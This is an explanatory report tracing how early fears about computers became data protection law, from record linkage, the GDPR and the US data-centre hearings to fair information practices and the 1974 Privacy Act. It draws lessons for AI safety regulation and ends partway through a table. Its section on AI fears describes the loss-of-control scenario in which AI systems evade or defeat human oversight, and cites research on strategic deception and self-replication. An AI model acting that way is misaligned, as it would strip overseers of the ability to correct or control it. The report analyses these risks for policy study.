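# How early fears about computers became data protection law, and what that suggests for AI safety

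## What data protection law is and why it is compared with AI safety

Data protection law sets duties for anyone who handles information about identifiable people and gives those people rights. A special public authority usually enforces it. The first data protection statutes, in the German state of Hesse in 1970 and in Sweden in 1973, were a response to the computer. Besides the misuse of records, people feared that computers would take their jobs, strengthen governments, reduce everyone to a number and slip out of human control. By the late 1970s, the main new body of law to come out of these fears governed only the handling of information about identifiable people.

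AI has raised a comparable range of worries, and legislators passed the first AI safety laws between 2023 and 2026. Data protection law is an obvious precedent for how general alarm about computing becomes legislation.

### The computer of 1965

In 1965 a computer was a large, expensive machine, usually owned by a ministry, tax office, bank or insurance company and run by trained staff in its own room. Citizens encountered it only through what it printed, such as tax demands and electricity bills. Much of its work was sorting, matching and adding up records that clerks had previously handled on paper. The legal scholar Spiecker gen. Döhmann writes in *The More the Merrier* that very few organisations had both the need and the resources for this, and that secret services and other arms of the state often pushed the technology forward. Early worries therefore focused more on government than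 on business.

European governments were introducing broad social reforms at the time, and a state that pays benefits needs a lot of information about the people it pays. According to *The Emergence of Data Protection Law* (2019), officials at first used computers only for research and planning. Towards the middle of the 1960s they began using them in daily administration, and the public began to notice. Several governments also planned central population data banks. "Data bank" was the period's term for a large computer file of records, or a set of linked files.

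Unlike a very big filing cabinet, a data bank allowed record linkage, the joining of entries about one person from separate files. For example, if a woman named Anna Berg appeared in three files under the same identity number, a data bank could join her three entries.

| File | Identity number | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 41207 | Clerk; claims an allowance for a brother who lives with her |
| Health | 41207 | Six weeks in a psychiatric ward, spring 1964 |
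| Housing | 41207 | Rents a two-room flat; lives alone |

Linking these files without the number is slow work, because the hospital has her under her maiden name, the housing office has misspelt her married name, and there are other Anna Bergs. A clerk could sort out one such case in an afternoon, but not a million of them. With the number, a computer can sort each file in numerical order, go through the three together and write a combined entry wherever the numbers match. No office has collected any new facts, but a housing officer can now read about the psychiatric ward, and a tax inspector can see that the brother she claims an allowance for is not listed at her address. She may be cheating, or he may have moved in last month and the housing file is out of date.

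Norway began issuing such numbers in 1964, to everyone counted in the 1960 census. Elsewhere, proposals for similar numbers fed fears that governments would use citizens' information against them, and critics spoke of "crib-to-grave dossiers". The underlying problem, according to Spiecker gen. Döhmann, is that once an office can use data for many purposes, the data are separated from the context in which the person gave them, and the person loses control of them.

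### Duties, rights and an authority

The main European data protection statute today is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). It covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Anna Berg's tax entry is personal data even with her name struck out, because the number can still be traced to her. She is the data subject. The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, in this case the housing office, and a company that runs the office's computers on its behalf is a processor. The controller needs one of six legal grounds for handling her data, such as her consent, a contract with her or a task in the public interest. It must specify its purposes and stick to them, hold no more data than it needs for them, keep the entries accurate and secure, and delete them when it no longer needs them. She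 can demand a copy, make the office correct mistakes and in some cases make it erase the entries. The office normally has a month to respond. If it does not act, she can complain to the data protection authority, an independent public body in each member state that supervises and enforces the law.

Joining her three files counts as processing under the regulation, so the housing office would need a legal ground for it, and her hospital stay falls under a general ban on using health data. One of the ban's ten exceptions covers substantial public interests laid down in a statute, provided the statute is proportionate and contains safeguards. A parliament can therefore still order the files joined, but an office may not join them quietly just because the computer makes it easy.

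Norway went further and relied on licensing, which required organisations to get the data protection authority's approval before they set up a register of personal data. Bygrave (2002), in *Data Protection Law*, counts Norway's regime among the very few that used licensing at all extensively.

Two limits on data protection law matter for the comparison with AI. One is that it covers only personal data. Facts about a company, or statistics that nobody can trace to a person, fall outside it, however much power they give to whoever holds them. The definition of personal data is still politically disputed. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

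The drafters of the early statutes treated automated data processing as a new technology with unknown consequences, much like atomic energy, and chose precaution. Spiecker gen. Döhmann explains that the statutes regulated the processing at its origin and typically did not address the decisions that came out of it, which was their other limit. If the housing office used accurate, lawfully obtained data to refuse Anna Berg a larger flat under a harsh rule, a law of that kind would give her little basis for challenging the refusal.

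Most people in the field agree that data protection laws aim to protect the privacy of individuals against large organisations. Bygrave thinks commentators accept this account too readily, and points out that many of the statutes never formally state which interests they serve. When a law doesn't state its aim, it is hard to show that it fell short, which complicates any judgement about what data protection law left out.

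### What people fear from AI

In this report, AI safety concerns are worries that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm through misuse, accidents, loss of human control or concentration of power. Most of them now centre on general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as writing malware or developing a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Accidents cause harm that nobody intended, as when a model invents a fact or produces faulty code and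 someone relies on it. The risk grows with AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, because people have less chance to step in before the damage occurs.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In the active form, systems behave in ways that evade or defeat human oversight. To do this, a system would need the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them in this way, and a setting that gave it access. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to correct them. Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. The worry dates from the early days of computing, when Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good,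 three of the field's founding figures, all raised it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to the active form of loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication. For each study, three of them separately judged whether the test measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the weakness was on the third question, because the test settings were artificial. This may be impossible to fix responsibly, since nobody should release a model onto the open internet to find out whether it can copy itself. The studies covered models only up to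 mid-2025, which are far behind the systems of late 2026, and the verdict does not cover the passive form.

Concentration of power differs from the other kinds because it can happen even when the technology works exactly as its operators intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how systems that work as intended could expand the influence of whoever controls them through surveillance, prediction and persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists more specific routes. One is a military power grab by a foreign enemy, by people at the companies that build the military's systems, or by politicians already in office. Another is economic. Suppose two countries grow along the same curve, one of them a year ahead. If both grow at a steady 3 percent, the leader stays 3 percent richer. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the leader always grows faster, and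 its lead widens in percentage terms as well as in absolute size. The argument depends on AI causing the growth rate to keep rising. Even then, a large lead would become a catastrophe only if the usual means of correction, such as courts and elections, also failed.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power among the five most severe. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent if organisations and governments carried on as usual. However, "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, and Hurricane Katrina alone did damage on that financial scale. The estimates are also averages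 of personal judgement, not measured frequencies, so they are better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what will happen.

### Narrowing

Narrowing turns a broad worry about a technology into enforceable rules about one part of that worry, while the other parts get no rule. Suppose a factory opens beside a small town, and residents object to the soot, the lorries at night and the owner's growing influence over the town council. The council passes one rule, a limit on how much soot the chimney may give off in an hour. An inspector can measure the soot, a court can fine the owner, and within a year washing hung outside stays clean. The rule works because it is narrow, whereas a rule that "factories shall not harm the town" would have given the inspector nothing to measure.

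The same rule can also fail. The lorries keep coming, the owner still dines with the mayor, and anyone who complains is told that the factory complies with the law. The anger that might have led to a second rule has gone. Still, not every worry needs its own rule. Traffic law may deal with the lorries, or the talk about the mayor may turn out to be gossip.

Lawmakers have ordinary reasons to narrow a broad concern. Michael Kirby, an Australian judge who chaired the group that drafted international privacy guidelines in 1978, wrote in his foreword to Bygrave's book that lawyers first try to squeeze a new problem into "old familiar bottles". Requiring evidence can also narrow what they address. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control over AI may look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when the danger is comparable, and that regulators who apply one standard of proof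 to every risk will tend to neglect it.

AI today resembles early computers in several ways. Only a few organisations could afford the leading computers, and only a few can afford to build a leading AI system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In both cases governments had to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting while the technology spread. But ordinary citizens in 1965 did not use computers, whereas Bengio and colleagues count almost a billion people using general-purpose AI by early 2026. Data protection law also had a natural complainant, the person whose data was held, and there is no equivalent when a model helps a stranger build a weapon or a government gains power that it never gives back.

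Will lawmakers narrow AI safety concerns as earlier lawmakers narrowed the fears about computers? If they do, which concerns will have no rule, in AI laws or anywhere else?

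## What people feared about computers, 1950 to 1970

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote about factory jobs in 1950 and about human control over machines in 1960, when computers were still mainly calculating machines. The earliest warnings about computers, including his, had little to do with personal records. Files on citizens became a public issue in the mid-1960s, around the time people began to complain that computers treated them as numbers, gave officials too much power and repeated mistakes that nobody could correct.

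### Machines too fast to stop

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common and comforting idea that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers have not put in. He used the example of programs that play checkers. A simple program gives each possible move points for such things as captured pieces and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also adjusts the points to fit the moves that led to wins in past games. If the programmer sets three points for a capture and one for freedom to move, the program may settle on two for each after many games, and then pass up a free capture because of point values the programmer never chose. Wiener reported that such programs could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

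Wiener concluded that the main danger was that people might come to understand a machine only long after it had finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. An off switch is therefore not enough, because the operators also have to find out in time that they should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt, having learned six months too late that nobody was buying the bottles. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the scoring rules of the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine could win on points and destroy the country. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

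Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine has no will and does only what people have instructed it to do. But Wiener's argument does not depend on a machine having a will, because the bottle factory in his example bankrupts its owner without one.

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow, which assumes that each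 improvement does not make the next one much harder to find. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good still wanted people to build the machine soon, because he believed that human survival depended on it.

In 1966 the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who later won a Nobel Prize, published the satire *The Great Computer* under the name Olof Johannesson. In it, computers become so efficient that people hand over one part of society after another, until nobody can manage without them, and then the computers fail. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, a history of the Swedish debate, reads the book as a warning against dependence on large, fragile systems and judges that it came somewhat too early. Sweden's major debate about computers began in 1970 and was mainly about privacy.

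All three writers were scientists, and other specialists disagreed with them. In 1973 a US government advisory committee wrote in *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping* that there was no evidence anyone could build a computer capable of "taking over" anything beyond its programming. The committee attributed the computer's inhuman reputation partly to publicity about machines that played chess and wrote poems.

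### Jobs

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought farm workers were safer, because their ground, crops and weather vary so much. In an unpublished 1949 essay, which the journalist John Markoff later described in the *New York Times*, he had warned of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if the new machines were combined with the value that the existing factory system placed on human beings. He also complained, in a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints, that trade union officials knew about wages and working conditions but could not deal with questions about "the very existence of labor".

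In March 1964 a group of American academics, journalists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that industrial societies distribute goods mostly through wages, so if automated factories could produce more with fewer workers, a growing number of people would have no wages to buy what the factories made. The signatories concluded that the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right, whether or not they had a job.

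A US government commission on automation answered in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on slow economic growth, and argued that the government could maintain employment by maintaining total spending in the economy. By then American unemployment had fallen to about 4 percent, which made the memorandum look alarmist. The commission accepted that some workers would lose out, and recommended public jobs and a minimum income for them. Neither the commission nor the memorandum proposed legal limits on what employers could do with computers.

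### Files on everyone

In *The Naked Society* (1964), the American journalist Vance Packard argued that employers, investigators, marketing firms and government offices were all prying into private life. Computers were one of the tools he described, along with hidden microphones and lie detectors. By 1966 they were central to the argument, because social scientists wanted Congress to fund a national data centre that would bring federal records together. Packard testified against the plan. Cappello's *These Machines Know Too Damn Much* quotes him as saying that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat" rather than a power seeker. Packard's fear did not depend on anybody having bad intentions, so it was hard to answer with assurances about the officials in charge.

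Alan Westin, an American law professor, defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Henderson (1972), in *The Growing Threat to Privacy Posed by Computer Data Banks*, quotes this definition and explains why computers had made the claim urgent. Scattered paper files had been so laborious to combine that people were protected without any law, and computers removed that protection. Henderson, a vice president at the computer manufacturer Honeywell, expected the law to control the users of computers and leave their makers largely alone, which was in his company's interest.

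The American committee of 1973 thought the popular fear of one giant file on everybody was premature. Few organisations could afford to merge files kept in different formats, and many guarded their own records. The committee also doubted the common picture of an outsider breaking into a data bank, because most leaks seemed to come from employees with legitimate access who took bribes or did favours for friends. It still considered the public's concern well founded. If every office used the same identity number, separate files could give organisations much of the power to monitor people that a central file would.

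### People as numbers

A punched card was a stiff paper card that stored information as a pattern of holes. Bent cards jammed the reading machines, so companies printed a warning on them not to fold, spindle or mutilate the card ("spindle" means to push it onto a spike, as clerks did with paper bills). American universities used punched cards to register students. In 1964, Berkeley students protesting against the university's restrictions on political activity adopted the warning as a slogan, asking the university not to fold, spindle or mutilate them. Their complaint was against the administration, and they used the card as a symbol of how it treated them. Elsewhere students damaged the cards, and the American committee noted that several schools and colleges had to give up automated registration as a result.

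The slogan also had a practical complaint behind it. Automated systems often made people choose from a short list of categories by ticking a box. Bureaucracies had used badly fitting categories long before computers, but a clerk could write an explanation in the margin of a paper file. A computer record usually had room only for what its designers had planned. Critics of Sweden's 1970 census similarly thought that personal identity numbers turned citizens into anonymous entries.

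### Power for whoever runs the machine

People worried that an agency running a shared government computer would put its own work first. Suppose a parliament and a ministry share a computer, and the ministry operates it because it has the programmers. A parliamentary committee asks how many families lost their housing benefit last year. The ministry runs the payroll first, then its own statistics, and the committee gets its answer after the vote, though nobody has broken a rule. An American committee described this worry in 1973, remarking that such arrangements tended to shortchange "the passengers on the system in favor of the driver".

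Citizens could lose out in the same way. If an office entered its public records into a computer and destroyed the paper files, a journalist who used to read them for free might have to pay for a program to search them. The committee was also concerned about data-processing staff, who gained from any increase in the use of data and tended to treat political questions as technical ones. For example, they treated whether every citizen should have a single number for all purposes as a question of efficient filing.

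Jerome Wiesner, then provost of MIT, warned in the magazine Computers and Automation (1971) that an "information tyranny" could develop. He wanted legislatures and courts to modernise the safeguards for individual privacy, so he was already proposing privacy rules in response to a fear about the balance of power. Some critics took a broader view, which implied that rights for individuals might not be enough. In a project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2012), a historian traces how growing data banks led people to speak of a "surveillance society" that depended on watching whole populations.

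### Mistakes that stay in the file

The simplest computer errors were wrong bills and demands for money that people did not owe. The American committee thought them more a nuisance than a threat, but it noticed that the anger they caused made it difficult to discuss more serious uses of computers calmly. Henderson also mentioned incorrect credit reports, which could damage a person's reputation.

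The committee's clearest example was the National Driver Register, a federal file of people whose driving licences a state had withdrawn or refused. Through it, Illinois could learn that Missouri had banned an applicant. Because checks were cheap, most states ran them on every applicant, not only suspicious ones. A typical day produced about 5,000 possible matches, which staff cut by hand to about 500 probable ones. The register's operators estimated that three quarters of these were correct. The other 125 or so people were wrongly matched, and at least one state made them prove that they had no record of a withdrawn licence. The errors were few compared with the number of applications, but the burden fell on people who could not see or influence the system.

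Errors also spread. If a police force sent an arrest report to a national file and a court later acquitted the suspect, news of the acquittal might never reach an employer who already had the report. Swedish critics added that people trusted printouts too much, since a computer can store old or unreliable information as neatly as any other kind.

Offices also could not always repair a computer system quickly when it failed. When the rates of French family allowances changed, the computer centre that paid 700,000 families in the Paris area broke down so badly that the authorities went back to manual work to process the emergency payments.

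### What the surveys found

The best-known survey of the period was a 1971 national poll of Americans sponsored by *Time* magazine and AFIPS, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies, which represented computing professionals. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) printed some of its results alongside those of a newer poll. In 1971, 54 percent agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40 percent disagreed. About 92 percent thought a person could not escape the influence of computers, yet 75 percent considered computerised credit files worthwhile. Roughly a third of the people in this and other polls expressed anxiety about computers and privacy, according to the American committee, and more specific questions usually drew a larger share. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*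 (1972) gives the overall result of a major national survey in its title.

By 1975, agreement with the statement about numbers had dropped to 37 percent among adults in the newer poll, by the magazine Creative Computing. This is weak evidence that opinion had changed, because the poll's 843 respondents lived in either the United States or Germany, and about a third had training or experience in computing.

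In June 1971, interviewers for a Canadian government survey asked 1,030 people about more of the fears. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports the answers.

| Statement about computers | Agreed (percent) |
|---|---|
| They will cause unemployment, or serious errors because they ignore human factors | 70 |
| They make you feel that people are just becoming numbers | 62 |
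| They are likely to lead to breaches of confidentiality | 53 |
| They threaten personal privacy | 37 |
| They will take over people's personal lives | 28 |
| They can think the way humans can | 14 |

The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in the same way. The largest group, about depersonalisation and loss of control, accounted for 17.4 percent of the variation in the answers, and the group about privacy and the misuse of personal information accounted for 4.3 percent. Canadians therefore differed much more over whether computers were diminishing and overpowering them than over privacy, though these figures do not measure how worried they were. People outside the mainstream of employment were among those who most feared depersonalisation and loss of control, while urban men in Ontario and British Columbia worried most about privacy.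 Few respondents seemed to suspect the government of bad motives, although many doubted its efficiency.

Press coverage could make worry about privacy look more widespread than it was. Ilshammar reports that during the 1970 census dispute in Sweden, Statistics Sweden found that only 13 percent of people had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, though 35 percent saw a risk of leaks. The agency was the target of the criticism, so it had an interest in reporting a low figure.

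The surveys say little about the power of experts and executives, because few pollsters asked about it. With that gap in mind, the six fears and the people who held them were:

1. Machines escape human control. Scientists such as Wiener, Good and Alfvén wrote about this, against the view of many other specialists. A minority of the public feared some version of it.
2. Automation destroys jobs. The public and specialists shared this fear, although the specialists disagreed about how many jobs would go and for how long.
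3. Organisations keep secret files on people. Both groups held this fear, but many data-processing specialists thought the popular version, a single file on everybody, was naive.
4. Computers treat people as numbers. This was mainly a fear of the public, and students made it famous.
5. Experts and executives gain power over parliaments and citizens. Scientists, officials and scholars put this most clearly, and critics of the Swedish census took it to a wider audience.
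6. Computers make errors that nobody can correct. The public knew this fear from its bills, and specialists knew it from the systems they studied.

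## How the United States arrived at fair information practices, 1965 to 1974

In 1965 a group of economists asked the federal government to bring its statistics together in a National Data Center, which gave Americans who worried about computers a single plan to oppose for the first time. The press, Congress and the universities argued about it for the next three years. The plan failed, but the argument led to a committee report in 1973 and a federal law in 1974, both of which dealt only with records about identifiable people.

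### A library for statistics

Economists wanted data that the government already had. Richard Ruggles, who headed the economics department at Yale, chaired a committee that met with federal agencies between 1962 and 1964 to find out what data they kept. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013), the committee counted more than 600 major data sets at 20 statistical agencies, stored on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for all of it, yet researchers often could not find out that a file existed. Agencies collected figures for their own operations and had little reason to preserve them or explain them to outsiders.

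In April 1965 the committee recommended that the Bureau of the Budget, the presidential office that coordinated federal statistics, set up a centre to keep the tapes and supply researchers with results. *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976) draws on interviews with the planners and compares the centre's intended role with that of the Library of Congress.

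The Bureau asked the economist Edgar Dunn to review the idea. Dunn thought that moving the tapes into one building would achieve little, because each agency arranged and classified its files in its own way. He believed researchers most needed a way to match records from different files.

Suppose officials want to know whether a job-training course raises wages. The Labor Department has records of who took the course, and the Social Security Administration has records of what people earn. The agencies' totals are not enough, because officials need to compare the average earnings of trainees with those of similar people who did not take the course. To make that comparison, a computer has to join records about particular people. The published result names nobody, but a police force might want the joined file.

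Dunn's report also listed 9,000 tapes that could form the core of a centre. He later explained that he had only wanted to save them until someone could decide which were worth keeping, but readers took the list as the start of something much larger. Ruggles did want large-scale centralisation. He persuaded the Bureau's director, Charles Schultze, to appoint another committee under the economist Carl Kaysen, with Ruggles as a member. Kaysen said afterwards that its members had expected a "totally unglamorous task", and they were still working on it when Congress took an interest.

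### The hearings of July 1966

Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, chaired a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy. He had recently investigated the government's use of personality tests and saw the data centre as a similar case. Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* quotes his opening remark that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets".

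Gallagher told the House in August that he was concerned about what an "innocent statistical center could turn into" as the years passed and officials pressed to add more information. He did not accuse the planners of wanting to spy on anybody. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Zang, 2024) describes a different objection from Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale. Reich argued that people cannot answer false information about them that an office sends out in secret. He regarded this as a denial of due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the government, even if the office meant no harm.

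Ruggles, Dunn and Raymond Bowman, the Bureau's head of statistical standards, made a reasonable case for the plan. They wanted totals and averages, not details about particular people. The Census Bureau had kept the answers it collected confidential under strict rules, and they expected a new centre to do the same. Dunn distinguished statistical systems, which produce information about groups, from intelligence systems, which produce information about individuals. Ruggles later added that centralising files could sometimes protect privacy better. This is plausible, since one office under one set of rules is easier to inspect than 20 offices with different practices.

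The defence failed when the subcommittee asked how the centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. According to Kraus, the witnesses could not say. The difference was hard to explain because a statistician and an investigator can both use the joined file from the job-training example. The planners had promised to release only results that identified nobody, but they had not worked out how to stop a later government from using the file for other purposes.

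Their reports had said very little about privacy. Yorsz found that they knew about the issue but assumed existing procedures would take care of it. Dunn later called his scant treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight" and explained that he had been writing for statisticians, who took confidentiality for granted. In October 1966, three months after the hearings, Kaysen's committee still asked for "maximum cross-linking" of different bodies of data and left Congress to set a general standard for disclosure. When Bowman started to draft a law for the centre in late 1967, he admitted that he did not know how to build in the safeguards.

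The hearings also shifted the debate from the power of the people who run computers to the handling of records. Packard, who became famous for his testimony about a bureaucratic Big Brother, had also warned that everyone would fall to some extent under the control of "the machine's managers". That fear would have applied even to a computer that held no personal records. Gallagher later listed five dangers, all of them problems with records: errors in the data, distortion by faulty machines, misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality. A subcommittee on the invasion of privacy could act on these, but it had no authority over the general balance of power between experts and citizens.

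### The plan dies and the data banks remain

Newspapers took Gallagher's side. The *Indianapolis Star* ran the headline "Big Brother Never Rests", and the *Wall Street Journal* asked Congress to get rid of the Budget Bureau's "incipient octopus". Citizens wrote to their representatives and to President Johnson. The Daughters of the American Revolution, a conservative patriotic society, passed a resolution warning of blackmail.

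The Bureau then scaled back the plan. In February 1967 Schultze agreed that the centre would hold only statistical summaries and samples, and Bowman later said that it would contain no file covering the whole population. A sample of one person in a thousand cannot serve as a file on everybody, so this addressed much of the original fear, but it did not save the plan. The American Statistical Association supported the idea in principle but thought Kaysen's committee had gone "too far, too fast". In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended that the government postpone the centre until it had fully explored how to protect privacy. By 1970 the Bureau's successor, the Office of Management and Budget, had stopped working on the plan.

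Critics had stopped the central data centre, but agencies kept linking records without it. The Census Bureau was already matching census answers with tax and social security records to check their accuracy. In 1970 Gallagher complained about a nationwide Army data bank on protest groups. A four-year Senate survey, published in 1974, counted 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals.

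Because the data banks already existed, critics turned to what rules should govern them. Some wanted to ban certain kinds of information. Arthur Miller, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told senators that psychiatric and medical material did not belong in a federal data centre. In 1971 Burt Neuborne of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called for an absolute ban on gathering information about lawful political activity. Most of the other proposals concerned procedure, such as telling people that a file existed and letting them correct it. According to Zang, a consensus formed among privacy advocates in 1971 that people should have some control over data about themselves.

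### The committee of 1973 and the machines that might take over

In early 1972 Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, appointed the advisory committee cited in the previous section. He asked it to examine the harm that "automated personal data systems" might cause, possible safeguards and remedies, and the use of Social Security numbers. This brief already excluded jobs, weapons and the automatic control of machinery.

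The committee included managers, social service officials, academics, two state legislators and a trade union official. In HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which the committee published in July 1973, the members recalled that probably most of them had felt no urgency at first. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses.

One committee member was Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he later became a leading critic of handing human judgements to machines. At least one member was therefore interested in more than record-keeping, but the committee spent only a few sentences of the report's second chapter, *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, on the fear that computers might take over, and dismissed it for lack of evidence.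 It pointed out that programming a computer to do anything complicated was difficult and expensive, and expected no dramatic breakthroughs in the next few years.

The committee then replaced the fear of machines with a more practical concern about the staff who ran them. It reasoned that if computers would not take control of their own accord, they would stay in the hands of trained specialists, who might shield an organisation's records from the people affected by them.

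That judgement was sensible on the evidence of 1973, but it addressed only the fear of a machine with a will of its own. Wiener had described a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal too fast for anyone to stop it, and such a machine needs no will. The committee mentioned computers of this kind in a footnote to its third chapter, *Safeguards for Privacy*. They were already controlling traffic and standing in for human decision makers in running power systems, factories and high-speed railways. The committee did not argue that these systems were safe. It left their social risks out of its report because they needed little information about identifiable people and kept it only briefly.

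### Files that work as intended

The committee looked beyond errors and leaks. It described a health service on an Indian reservation in the American Southwest that kept computer records on about 14,000 people, many of them poor and seriously ill. The system listed every contact with a patient and every missed test, so doctors could press for the tests at the next visit. The committee found this hard to object to and thought the patients were better off with the service, but it noticed that the same design could help an organisation control people.

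One of its examples was a patient who comes to the clinic with a scratched wrist and blames a rusty nail. The computer shows that he has had treatment for an emotional disorder. The staff could bandage the wrist and send him home, or commit him as a potential suicide. The record may be accurate, and knowing about it might save his life, but it might also lead the staff to disbelieve him about the nail. The committee hoped that the two outcomes were about equally likely. It asked whether they were and whether they should be, but answered neither question.

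The committee thought the underlying problem was that people had too little influence over the organisations that kept records on them. When a factory makes shoddy goods, customers complain or go elsewhere and the managers soon hear about it, but somebody with a complaint about a government file usually has nowhere else to go. The committee suggested that losing control might matter more to people than how much organisations knew about them. In a small town everyone knows everyone's business, but people also know who is gossiping about them and can call them to account.

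### Privacy as a shared say

In *Safeguards for Privacy* the committee turned this complaint into a legal proposal. It expected little help from the courts under existing law. Someone refused a job may never learn that a record was the cause, the financial loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and few people can afford to sue a large organisation on principle. A general right to privacy would not help much either, because judges would still have to work out what it meant for records.

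Westin and others had defined privacy as the individual's right to decide what others learn about them. The committee thought this gave individuals too much power, because most records serve both the individual and the organization that keeps them. A bank could not lend money if the borrower alone decided what the loan record contained, but the committee did not want the bank to decide alone either. It therefore defined privacy in record-keeping as a right to participate in decisions about what a record contains and how others use it. It wanted the law to treat any recording or use without procedures for this participation as an "unfair information practice", unless a statute specifically allowed it.

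Five principles followed, which the committee called principles of fair information practice. In plain words:

1. Nobody may run a system of personal records in secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
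5. An organisation must make sure that its data are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee admitted that its definition offered no basis for deciding in advance which data organisations should record, or why, or when. It provided only a procedure for settling such questions. Under the five principles, the patient with the scratched wrist can read his record, correct mistakes in it and object if the clinic gives it to his employer, but he gets no guidance on whether a past illness should count against his account of the nail.

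The errors in the National Driver Register, the federal file of withdrawn driving licences, show another gap. About 125 of its 500 or so probable matches a day were wrong, which over 250 working days would come to more than 31,000 wrong matches a year. Suppose Missouri has banned one John Doe, and the register matches him to a different John Doe who applies for a licence in Illinois. The Missouri record is accurate, so a right to correct it does not help the applicant. The organisation's duty to make data reliable for their intended use covers the mistake but does not settle whether the state or the applicant has to prove it.

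The committee also considered the strongest available remedy, a federal agency that would register or license every automated system of personal data. It rejected the idea because too many different organisations used such systems, and the harm depended as much on the setting as on the computer. It also doubted that so large an agency was needed or had enough public support, and thought that licensing would be costly and might block useful projects. It did not object to existing regulators, such as those for hospitals and insurers, applying safeguards in their own fields.

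Instead, the committee proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated personal data systems, public and private. Breaches would lead to criminal penalties and civil lawsuits. The committee had objected that people rarely sue, so it recommended punitive damages, group lawsuits and payment of successful claimants' legal fees. It also opposed a universal identity number and wanted people to be able to refuse to give their Social Security number unless a federal law required it.

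### What the Privacy Act kept and lost

In May 1974 Senator Sam Ervin and several colleagues introduced a bill based partly on the committee's report. Ervin had led the Senate's investigation of Watergate, which had exposed break-ins, wiretaps and the misuse of government files against political opponents. He had also investigated the Army, whose agents had watched churches, campuses and public meetings and entered records on civilians into at least four computers, sorted by their beliefs, memberships or where they lived.

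*Senate Report No. 93-1183* (Senate Committee on Government Operations, 1974) and Zang's account of the final law show that the bill shrank between May and December.

| | Bill as introduced, May 1974 | Senate committee's version, September 1974 | Privacy Act, December 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | All government bodies and private organisations with personal information systems | Federal agencies and some systems run with federal money | Federal agencies and some of their contractors |
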